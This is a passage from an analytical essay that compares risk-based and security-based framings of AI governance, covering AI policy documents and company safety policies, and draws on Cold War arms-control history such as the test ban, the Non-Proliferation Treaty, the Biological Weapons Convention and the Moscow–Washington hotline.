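That dilemma is easier to manage under a risk logic than under a threat logic. A politician who has staked the state's authority on an existential threat will have a harder time persuading people next time if the danger turns out to be slower to arrive or smaller than she said. A regulator who asks for testing and a safety margin needs to show only that serious harm is plausible, and can tighten or relax the rule as evidence comes in. Many AI researchers disagree deeply about how likely catastrophe is, but they can still agree to test for it.

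Managing a danger as a risk also does not require identifying an enemy. A faulty model can cause harm no matter who built it, and regulators can write a rule that addresses the fault without accusing anyone. Two rival governments could adopt the same testing standard without either conceding that it is the danger.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend the risk frame for AI largely on these grounds, in an article published by the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá. They found that documents from the same government can frame AI very differently. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, about 20 per cent of the passages they coded concerned regulation and under 2 per cent concerned militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, about 3 per cent concerned regulation and about 11 per cent militarization.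 They suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language, but they had too few texts to tell whether the party in power does too.

Advocates of risk management think governments with different interests can accept it more readily than emergency measures, and that it avoids a permanent sense of crisis. They would eventually like AI to come under ordinary regulation. They note that many proposals can be made without security language. Biden's executive order on AI, for instance, required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and aviation and pharmaceutical companies have long had similar obligations.

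They do not compare what happened under each kind of text, so their recommendation rests on theory. They also think securitization would probably have to come first if a government or an international agency were to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability. If so, the risk frame is best at securing milder forms of restraint. The ease of revision also has a drawback, since President Trump was able to revoke Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

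### Where the two logics mix

Speakers rarely use only one of the two logics in the table. European Union documents of 2007 and 2008 described climate change as an "inescapable threat" that called for "extraordinary action", but also proposed long-term strategies to manage its effects. Morsut and Rhinard attribute this partly to the Union's foreign policy officials, who work on security in the traditional sense. Odeyemi (2021), in *Conceptualising climate-riskification for analysing climate security*, identifies two common criticisms of Corry's theory, which are that the two logics overlap and that riskification may do more harm than good. Odeyemi defends the concept with his finding that Security Council members have made claims about risk when discussing climate change.

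Riskification is as hard to distinguish from securitization by a government's measures as by its words. Morsut and Engen cite COVID-19 lockdowns and mask mandates as an example of riskification, because governments explained them openly and much of the public considered them legitimate. But lockdowns were also urgent and temporary, and they suspended freedoms that governments don't normally restrict, so they look at least as much like extraordinary measures. McDonald observes that governments responded to both terrorism and climate change mainly with risk management, even though terrorism is the standard example of a securitized threat. A government may respond to the same attack with both kinds of measure, such as invading a country and screening luggage for the next twenty years.

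The distinction still holds in these cases if we apply it to individual claims and measures rather than to a whole issue. A single AI company's policy can contain both approaches. OpenAI is managing a risk when it tests a model against a threshold, but it is guarding against particular adversaries when it keeps a capability from the public because criminals or foreign states might use it.

### When precaution is too weak or too slow

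A more serious objection is that managing a danger can mean accepting it. The United Nations took up adaptation to climate change because experts no longer believed that countries would cut emissions enough. Flood defences and early warnings save lives, but they do not restrain the use of fossil fuels. A comparable policy for AI would protect hospitals and computer networks against misuse while leaving developers free to build whatever they liked. That may be sensible for harms a society can recover from, but it gives little protection against an irreversible loss of control, because nobody could strengthen the safeguards after they had failed.

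Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge another weakness, drawn from research on counter-terrorism. When officials describe danger as a permanent possibility spread through everyday life, people may come to see insecurity as normal and start to police themselves.

Precautionary rules also take time to write. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of chatbots built on large language models, and the power to fine providers of the most capable models came more than five years later. Models change faster. In February 2026, OpenAI launched the first model it treated as High in cyber capability, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, and seven months later it designated one as Critical. A company's own thresholds can keep up better than legislation can, but the company can also rewrite them.

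Anthropic's original policy was to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards were not adequate for them. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the third version of the policy, from February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promised regular risk reports and a published roadmap for its safety work instead.

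The original rule depended only on what a model could do and how well the company could contain it. The new one also depends on how close the nearest competitor is, which does not affect how dangerous the model is. If two equally strong developers adopted it, neither would have a significant lead, so neither would have to pause, however poor their safeguards. The rule would bind only a company with a significant lead, even though the pressure to cut corners is greatest when a race is close.

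Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that a promise the company would have broken under pressure was worth little, and that regular reports at least let outsiders see the risks it is taking. Its reasoning is also hard to fault for a single company, which gains no safety from pausing if its rivals don't. Truman reasoned similarly when he told Baruch not to throw away the gun. Fear of falling behind weakened Anthropic's restraint even though the company had named no enemy and declared no emergency.

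A law can remove part of this problem. Every company that offers a covered model in Europe has the same systemic-risk duties, whatever its rivals do, and the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. But the law doesn't bind companies that operate only outside Europe, and the governments that write it also compete. When the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, it cited both delays in preparing technical standards and the competitiveness of European business.

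## How security reasons produced limits on nuclear and biological weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union had far more to fear from falling behind than any company has, yet they agreed to several limits on weapons. In 1963 they gave up testing nuclear weapons above ground. In 1968 they signed a treaty to stop the weapons from spreading, and in 1972 another banning biological weapons. American presidents defended all three as good for national security. They made this case to the public in speeches, and declassified records show what persuaded the officials whose support they needed.

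### The test ban of 1963

The nuclear powers began negotiating an end to tests in 1958 and soon disagreed about inspection. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away, but a small underground explosion can be hard to tell from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three visits a year and the United States was asking for seven. Meanwhile, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had conducted a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association.

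The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. This removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, as the JFK Library notes in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and the final talks in Moscow took only twelve days. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A state may still test underground as long as no radioactive debris travels beyond its borders, an exception Atomic Archive describes in *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Any party may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

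President Kennedy gave the public four arguments for the treaty in his televised *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* on 26 July 1963. The treaty might reduce tension and lead to further agreements. It would cut radioactive fallout, which reached people in countries that had never consented to the tests. It could help stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. It would also do more for American security than unlimited competition in testing, because a country does not always become safer by adding arms when its adversary is doing the same.

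Kennedy used both humanity framing and national framing. He called the treaty a victory for mankind and warned that a nuclear exchange of less than an hour could kill more than 300 million people. But he also assured his audience that American forces could still survive an attack and destroy the attacker, and that the treaty banned only tests the United States could police itself. He acknowledged that it would not reduce stockpiles, stop weapons production or restrict the use of weapons in war. These limits would have reassured a senator who feared the Soviet Union, though they might have disappointed someone more concerned about humanity.

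Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and doubtful senators would listen to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The Chiefs judged the treaty in a secret paper, the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. They had set four conditions. First, the Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, an important lead in nuclear technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. Second, successful cheating must not seriously change the military balance. Third, withdrawal must be simple. Fourth, if the treaty failed either of the first two conditions, it had to bring enough other advantages to compensate.

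The treaty fell short on the Soviet lead. The Chiefs believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs and that the United States could not catch up without testing in the atmosphere. Soviet scientists could probably match the American lead in small battlefield weapons by testing underground. The earlier *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (published by the Office of the Historian) required that the Soviet Union have no militarily significant advantage in nuclear technology when the treaty took effect. The August wording was looser because it allowed a Soviet lead that the United States could overcome.

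The Chiefs nevertheless supported the treaty. They had never attached much importance to bombs of the size it would rule out, and they judged the United States clearly ahead in its overall ability to fight a strategic nuclear war. They thought the Soviet Union could learn little by cheating. They did not mention fallout in their statement. Public protest about fallout had helped push both governments towards a ban, but the Chiefs were weighing the treaty's effect on the contest with the Soviet Union.

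The political gain that most interested the Chiefs was a further split between the Soviet Union and China, which they wrote would compensate for foreseeable changes in nuclear technology. Kennedy also hoped to stop China from getting the bomb, which he regarded as a grave danger. In July he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act to prevent it or would accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. The treaty did deepen the split, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

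The Chiefs also asked for four safeguards:

- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- modern nuclear laboratories that could keep their scientists
- readiness to resume atmospheric testing promptly
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

Only the last of these promises had much to do with whether other countries obeyed the treaty. The rest would keep American weapons development going and limit the damage if the treaty collapsed. The Chiefs' most serious worry was that the treaty would create "euphoria" in the West and weaken its willingness to pay for defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the promises were key to winning over the Senate, which approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

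The record of testing shows how much the safeguards mattered. By the usual tallies, the United States carried out about 350 tests through 1963, an average of 18 a year, and about 680 from then until its last test in 1992, an average of 24 a year. The Soviet Union carried out about 220 tests before 1964 and 490 later, so its yearly average also rose. Neither country again tested as often as it had in 1962, but both continued underground for more than 25 years. France and China did not sign the treaty, and they stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and 1980 respectively, according to the National Security Archive.

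The treaty was therefore a success for public health but only a weak restraint on weapons. The National Security Archive even argues that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new arms by making underground tests routine. That may overstate the treaty's role, since both countries already had underground programmes. But under the safeguards, the United States accepted the treaty on the condition that testing continued. Both countries gave up large atmospheric tests. The United States also gave up some knowledge of how nuclear explosions affect missiles and radar, while the Soviet Union kept its lead in very large bombs and did not have to admit any inspectors.

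### Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading

In his address, Kennedy asked Americans to imagine nuclear weapons in the hands of countries "stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible". He predicted more accidental wars and more local conflicts that would draw in the great powers. Earlier that year he had said that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the weapons by the 1970s. Neither superpower had much to gain from their spread. Each could already threaten to destroy the other, and another country with a bomb would be one more government that neither could control.

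China's test made the spread of nuclear weapons an urgent problem, and President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence. In January 1965 the committee advised him that new nuclear forces would eventually threaten the United States directly, even if they first belonged to friendly countries, and would reduce American influence. This was a national security argument for preventing allies as well as enemies from acquiring nuclear weapons.

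Soviet leaders worried most about West Germany. The United States was considering a "multilateral force", a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, partly to give the West Germans a share in nuclear defence. Soviet leaders saw the fleet as a step towards a German bomb and would not accept a treaty that allowed such a force. After Johnson let the plan lapse, the two governments could agree on a text. Under the treaty, the United States could still station nuclear weapons in allied countries as long as American forces kept control of them.

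The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states may keep their weapons but must not give them to anyone or help others to make them. Every other member promises never to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognises a right to civilian nuclear energy and commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline.

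The superpowers gave up little under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. They kept their own arsenals and agreed not to give nuclear weapons to their allies, which by then neither much wanted to do. The world had some 39,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's supporters had to persuade governments without nuclear weapons to join. Many of these governments had a security reason to agree, since a country that gives up nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours do the same. West Germany and Japan could also rely on American protection, but they delayed ratifying the treaty until 1975 and 1976. Non-nuclear governments would not at first accept a permanent commitment, so the treaty provided for a conference after twenty-five years to decide how long it should last. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.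 India refused to join because the treaty barred countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them while letting the existing nuclear powers keep theirs. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that non-nuclear members keep their promise. Each must sign an agreement that covers all its nuclear material. Plant operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare these with their own measurements. Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras to monitor the material. These "safeguards" (the Joint Chiefs used the word differently) are meant to detect quickly whether anyone has diverted enough material for a bomb, and to deter attempts by making detection likely.

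In 1946 Lilienthal's advisers had rejected relying on inspectors in nationally owned plants. This later became acceptable partly because the United States and the Soviet Union were no longer proposing to give up their own weapons, so both would still have their arsenals if an inspector missed something in a smaller country. But the advisers' doubts were partly right. Inspectors mainly visited sites that governments had declared, and after the 1991 Gulf War they found that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a secret weapons programme. The agency then wrote an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but members choose whether to sign it.

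India had already exposed another gap in May 1974, when it exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. India called the explosion peaceful, and it had not broken the treaty because it had never joined. The exporting countries concluded that they had to control what they sold. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, require safeguards on a list of nuclear exports and call for restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

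A treaty needs the consent of the countries it restricts, but suppliers can agree on export controls among themselves. This made the controls quicker to set up, but many developing countries resented being left out and saw the controls as a cartel. The suppliers were also hard to persuade, because they had to give up sales. France abandoned plans to provide plutonium plants to South Korea and later Pakistan under American pressure, but West Germany went ahead with a large nuclear contract with Brazil.

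By the 1990s the suppliers required any customer without recognised nuclear status to place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. In 2008 they exempted India, whose nuclear test had brought them together, from this rule. The Bush administration had urged the exemption because it wanted India as a partner and, in part, as a counterweight to China. A restriction adopted for security reasons was thus relaxed because of a different view of American security.

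Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty and the export controls probably helped, but American alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from building nuclear weapons. Nobody can say with confidence how many would have built them without the treaty.

### Giving up biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons for almost thirty years when Richard Nixon became president in 1969. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government on arms control, described the programme in *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (2001). In the 1950s the army secretly released harmless aerosols 173 times in Minneapolis, St Louis and Winnipeg to work out how many anthrax bombs it would need to attack Soviet cities. It had a production plant in Arkansas from 1954 and, by published accounts, tested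 its weapons on animals in the South Pacific in 1968. The results suggested that such weapons could kill people, livestock and crops over large areas, but how they would perform remained considerably uncertain.

Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defence, asked for a review of these weapons in April 1969, partly because he expected public criticism, according to the National Security Archive. No president had ordered a thorough review for fifteen years. In October, National Security Council staff summarised the findings in a ten-page top-secret paper. They argued on military grounds that infection takes time, so an attack would not stop an enemy from striking back. A government might not notice an attack for days and could not respond quickly with diseases of its own. Nobody could be sure of confining the effects. In an all-out nuclear war, killing more of the population with disease would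 probably be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

The staff set out four options, from keeping every kind of biological weapon to keeping only defensive research. Laird's office recommended defensive research alone. Every other agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs, who may have wanted to keep more. The staff thought a full programme would do unacceptable political damage without any military advantage to justify it. They saw a possible use for incapacitating weapons, but only against a poor and unprepared enemy that could not escalate.

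Nixon announced his decision on 25 November in his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). He renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, limited future work to defence and supported a British draft treaty. He spoke of global epidemics and harm to future generations, and said that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The secret summary contains no such appeal. It mentions that a clandestine attack could kill many Americans, but otherwise weighs military usefulness against political disadvantages. Nixon may have been sincere, but his advisers did not need to share his concern for mankind to reach the same conclusion.

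The same officials reviewed chemical and biological weapons together, and moral revulsion applied to both, but Nixon gave up only biological weapons, which his advisers thought he did not need. He called the use of chemical weapons repugnant to mankind's conscience and promised that the United States would never be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones, but he kept a stockpile of about 30,000 tons of chemical agents. The council's staff believed that Soviet chemical forces in Europe were stronger than American ones, and that an American response in kind would force Soviet troops to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing too. The government also wanted to keep using tear gas in Vietnam. Officials stopped treating the two kinds of weapon as one subject, and *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) abolished the joint term "chemical and biological warfare" inside the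 government.

Meselson had given another reason in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 30 April 1969, published as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. He argued that a biological attack on a nuclear power would be foolish, because disease does not damage missiles and the victim would have days to fire them. But for a small or poor country without nuclear weapons, disease might be a cheap way to threaten a much stronger one, and he argued that the United States was showing such countries how by developing the technology. In a much later interview, Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalled reaching this view in 1963 after an officer explained that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought it was in the United States' interest to keep strategic weapons "so expensive that nobody could afford them but us".

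Meselson's argument that the American programme would help weaker states was about preserving an American advantage, and it would have made sense even to someone indifferent to the victims of disease. It is unclear how much it influenced Nixon. The council's summary states that biological agents were relatively cheap and that almost any industrial country could produce them, but it does not argue that the American programme would help weaker states. The surviving arguments for the decision rely more on the weapons' lack of military use and the political damage of keeping them. Meselson had campaigned for the decision, so his account may give his own argument more weight than it had at the time.

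The Soviet Union had wanted one treaty to cover both chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted a separate ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature the next year. Nixon told the Senate in August 1972 that the convention would enhance American security (quoted in Nixon Foundation, *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy*, 2012). The Senate approved the convention in 1974, and it came into force in 1975.

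The Biological Weapons Convention bars its members from developing, producing or keeping biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or any equipment for using them as weapons. Research on vaccines and other defences remains legal. The convention was the first worldwide treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but Meselson points out that it created no organisation, inspections or built-in penalties. A government that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

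American officials had insisted on being able to detect nuclear tests, but they accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspection, most likely because they had already decided to give up the weapons whatever others did. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States' nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, and biological weapons of its own would have added little. In 1963, the Joint Chiefs had asked whether successful cheating would change the balance of power. Most of the American government thought that cheating on a biological weapons ban would not change it.

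The Soviet government did cheat. Former officials of its programme, cited by Meselson, said it believed Nixon's renunciation was a hoax to hide a secret American effort. It knew the United States had run a large weapons programme and was ahead in molecular biology, so it expanded its own preparations. In the early 1980s it built a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan with ten fermentation tanks of 20,000 litres each, ready to produce anthrax for bombs if war came. The plant's deputy director later said it had done test runs but never made a stockpile. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

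Nixon's renunciation was therefore unusually complete for the United States but did almost nothing to restrain its main rival. Sears counts the convention among the attempts to protect humanity that at least partly succeeded. That judgement is fair if success means wide acceptance of the rule, since 184 states had joined by 2022, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. But for its first two decades, the convention failed to get both superpowers to stop preparing to use disease as a weapon.

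### What governments would not give up

Security reasons favoured restraint in these cases when a limit preserved an advantage, restricted others or required giving up little of military value. The test ban left the United States ahead in overall nuclear strength. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted mainly countries without nuclear weapons. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which most of his advisers thought useless and which might have helped weaker states.

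This explanation would be circular if our only evidence that a weapon had little value were that a government gave it up. The declassified papers help because officials wrote them before the outcome. The council's staff dismissed biological weapons a month before Nixon announced his decision, and the Joint Chiefs said that they had never thought the largest bombs important. By contrast, officials saw a use for chemical weapons and kept the stockpile.

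The papers also show that military value is partly a matter of opinion. The Joint Chiefs did not share the other agencies' view that biological weapons had little military value. The Soviet government had an enormous nuclear arsenal but still decided to build more biological weapons, having formed a different view of what its rival was doing. These differences left room for persuasion about what security required. People such as Meselson took advantage of this, and they were most successful when the weapon they opposed already had few defenders.

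The pattern also leaves out verification. Kennedy wanted a ban on all nuclear tests, and he too defended it as a security measure, but he did not get it, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The 1963 treaty banned roughly those tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Governments could do without inspections when cheating was easy to detect, as with tests in the air, or when they thought it would not matter, as with biological weapons, but neither condition held for a weapon that was both valuable and easy to hide.

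Neither superpower gave up anything it believed decisive in any of the three cases. Kennedy told the country that it would keep all the nuclear strength it needed, and Nixon kept nuclear weapons to deter anyone who might use disease as a weapon. The countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons made a larger sacrifice. Sweden, for example, belonged to no alliance and had done serious research on a bomb before it signed. But it had no arsenal and gave up only the option of building one, and many Swedish politicians had come to think that a small nuclear force would make their country more of a target.

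South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then dismantled them all. It had six bombs when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme. He later said that the deterrent had become unnecessary as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left Angola. The approaching end of white rule may also have influenced him.

Ukraine comes closest to an exception. It inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and some of its politicians wanted to keep them as protection against Russia. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine would have had to spend heavily before it could rely on the weapons. By 1996 it had sent all the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, financial help and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded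 the rest of the country in 2022.

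## How rivals came to treat accidental war as a common danger

A government that refuses to give up a valuable weapon may still fear starting a war with it by mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union went on building nuclear weapons through the 1960s, but leaders in both countries came to fear that a radar fault or a late message could start a war that neither had chosen. From 1963 they signed a series of agreements to reduce the risk of such a war without limiting arms. Diplomats call these agreements confidence-building measures.

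### Common interests and common aversions

Arthur Stein's *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) explains why enemies find some agreements much easier to keep than others. Stein, an American political scientist, assumed that states look after themselves and have no authority above them, but argued that even such states sometimes do better by deciding jointly. In what he called a dilemma of common interests, both sides would gain from restraint, but each would gain still more by cheating while the other holds back. In a dilemma of common aversions, the two sides disagree about which outcome is best but agree on one they want to avoid.

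The table gives an example of each. The scores are illustrative and run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's score first.

| Choices | Arms race (common interest) | Two warships on crossing courses (common aversion) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A holds back, B presses on | 1, 4 | 3, 4 |
| A presses on, B holds back | 4, 1 | 4, 3 |
| Both press on | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the arms race, A does better by arming, whatever B does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B arms. B reasons the same way, so both arm and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. An agreement to hold back therefore has to define cheating and let each side detect it. Stein gives the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, as an example. The same temptation to cheat led to the quarrel over inspectors that kept underground explosions out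 of the 1963 test ban.

The captains of the two warships have no such temptation. If one expects the other to hold course, he does best by giving way, because otherwise they will collide. If both stop, they only waste time. Each would rather go first, but both are better off with any rule about who gives way than with no rule. The ordinary rule is that a ship yields to one crossing from its right. Stein calls such a rule self-enforcing because a captain who breaks it immediately endangers his own ship.

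A false alarm on a radar screen is closer to what Stein calls an assurance game. Both governments most want peace, but each would want to fire if it believed the other had already attacked. Each needs to know what the other is doing, and Stein thinks an agreement in this situation only needs to supply that information.

### The missile crisis and the hotline

Both governments had worried about surprise attack and accidental war for years. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and experts met in Geneva in 1958 without conclusive results, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department history. Also in 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested to American officials a direct line between the two leaders (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington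 Hotline in the Six-Day War*). By the summer of 1962 both governments had included better communication between leaders in their draft treaties on general disarmament. But the Soviet Union would not separate this proposal from the rest of its disarmament plan, which had little chance of agreement.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how slowly Washington and Moscow communicated. On 26 October, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter suggesting a way out. Translating, encoding and transmitting it through the American embassy in Moscow took about half a day. Before Kennedy answered, Moscow radio broadcast a second message with tougher terms. The same day, an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Khrushchev later pointed out that his forces could have taken it for a bomber. When he agreed to withdraw the missiles, he had the decision read out on the radio to save time.

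In December the United States proposed a communications link that the two countries could adopt separately from any other measure. Their representatives signed a memorandum setting up the link in Geneva on 20 June 1963. It made each government responsible for the line on its own territory and for delivering messages promptly to its leader. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. A message could now reach the Kremlin in minutes instead of hours, according to a history quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History* (2024). Officials chose teletype over a telephone because they feared that leaders would speak hastily or that interpreters would make mistakes.

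Kennedy called the agreement "a limited but practical step" towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. Because the memorandum was an executive agreement, he did not have to persuade the Senate to approve it, though he did have to for the test ban a few weeks later. The later measures against accidental war did not need a Senate vote either.

### The hotline in the war of 1967

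The first serious message came on 5 June 1967, hours after Israel attacked Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War. It reached Washington at 7:59 in the morning, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and by 10 June President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had exchanged 20 messages. According to Simon and Simon, one of these was a retransmitted telegram between the two countries' foreign ministers.

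The hotline worked best on 8 June. Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats had attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent planes from its carriers to investigate. Soviet ships were watching the fleet and might have thought the United States was joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin what the planes were doing. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

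Two days later, as Israeli forces advanced into Syria, a Soviet ally, Kosygin used the line to warn that if they did not stop, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". The Americans made no threats in return and replied that Israel was about to cease fire. Meanwhile, Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet to move closer to Syria, knowing that Soviet ships would notice. The two leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and the fighting ended that day.

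Johnson later told Kosygin that their messages had eased the situation. Simon and Simon find this only partly true. Neither side used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, when it might have been most useful. They also suspect that Soviet leaders had drafted the first message in advance to gain time for their Arab allies, although the evidence is circumstantial because few Soviet records are available. On 6 June the Soviet government took ten hours to send a message after its leaders had apparently settled the contents, which would have been a long delay even by telegram. A fast line helps only if both governments can decide quickly and want to reassure each other.

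### Accidents and false alarms

Sending a warning over the hotline was voluntary until 1971. By then American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain and Greenland, and the SALT delegations had formed a separate group to discuss accidental war. During the talks, Soviet negotiators proposed that the superpowers also act together against a provocative attack by a third nuclear power. The Americans took this to mean China and refused. On 30 September 1971, the two governments signed a narrower agreement that required warnings of nuclear accidents, and another that added satellite circuits to the hotline.

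The U.S. Department of State's text of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* requires each country to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each must do the same if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or suffer interference, and this could create such a risk. Each must also give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory towards the other country. The preamble refers to the consequences of nuclear war for "all mankind", but neither government had to name the other as the enemy. In Corry's terms, the two governments were governing the conditions that make harm possible.

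Under the agreement, each government improves its own safeguards "as it deems necessary" and decides whether a false alarm is serious enough to report. In November 1979, test data made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported missiles rising from the United States, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false. There is no public evidence that either government warned the other during these alarms. Brezhnev complained to President Carter after the 1979 alarm appeared in the press. Reporting such an alarm would have revealed a weakness in the warning system, so even a government that feared accidental war could prefer not to report one.

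### Ships at close quarters

American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed near an American carrier in the Norwegian Sea. Admirals on both sides had reason to worry that a young captain's bravado could sink a ship and cause a crisis between their governments.

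The American navy secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Just over two weeks earlier, Nixon had mined the harbours of North Vietnam, which Soviet ships were supplying. The agreement requires ships to avoid hindering the other side's formations and to keep a safe distance when following them. Ships may not simulate an attack by aiming weapons at a passing ship. Navies must use agreed signals and usually give three to five days' warning of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from both navies meet every year to review complaints. The Soviets had wanted fixed minimum distances, but the American navy refused because they would have restricted its surveillance.

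American estimates put serious incidents at more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s and about forty a year in the early 1980s. The agreement's rules and annual meetings probably account for some of the decline. Improving relations between the two countries at the time of signing might alone have made captains more careful, but relations were bad again by the early 1980s. Nobody has published a full list of incidents that would settle the question.

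The agreement did not end deliberate confrontations. Soviet ships rehearsed attacks on American carriers in the Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. In February 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ships that had entered waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage. The captains acted deliberately, so an agreement meant to prevent misunderstanding could not stop them.

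### From general promises to routine notices

Nixon and Brezhnev made a broader promise in the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which they signed on 22 June 1973. It commits the two countries to act so as to avoid nuclear war and to consult urgently if one seems likely. Alpha History's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War (1973)* notes that it contains few specifics. The Soviet Union had first proposed that the two countries renounce using nuclear weapons against each other, but Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger found this unacceptable and negotiated a weaker commitment. He valued the result partly as a legal basis for resisting Soviet moves against NATO, the Middle East or China.

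Four months later Brezhnev suggested that the Soviet Union might send troops to the Middle East alone if the United States would not join it in enforcing a ceasefire. American officials raised the alert level of their forces, including nuclear forces, in response. The promise to consult may have encouraged both governments to keep talking, but it did not stop either from using the risk of war to pressure the other.

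The agreements of the 1980s made communication more routine. On 15 September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals, with staff who exchange standard notices over a dedicated link. The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) was meant to reduce the danger of war caused by "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". On 31 May 1988 the governments agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The 1971 rule had covered only launches that went beyond national territory towards the other country. The new agreement's preamble, reprinted in Russian Life (2009), reaffirms the earlier obligations.

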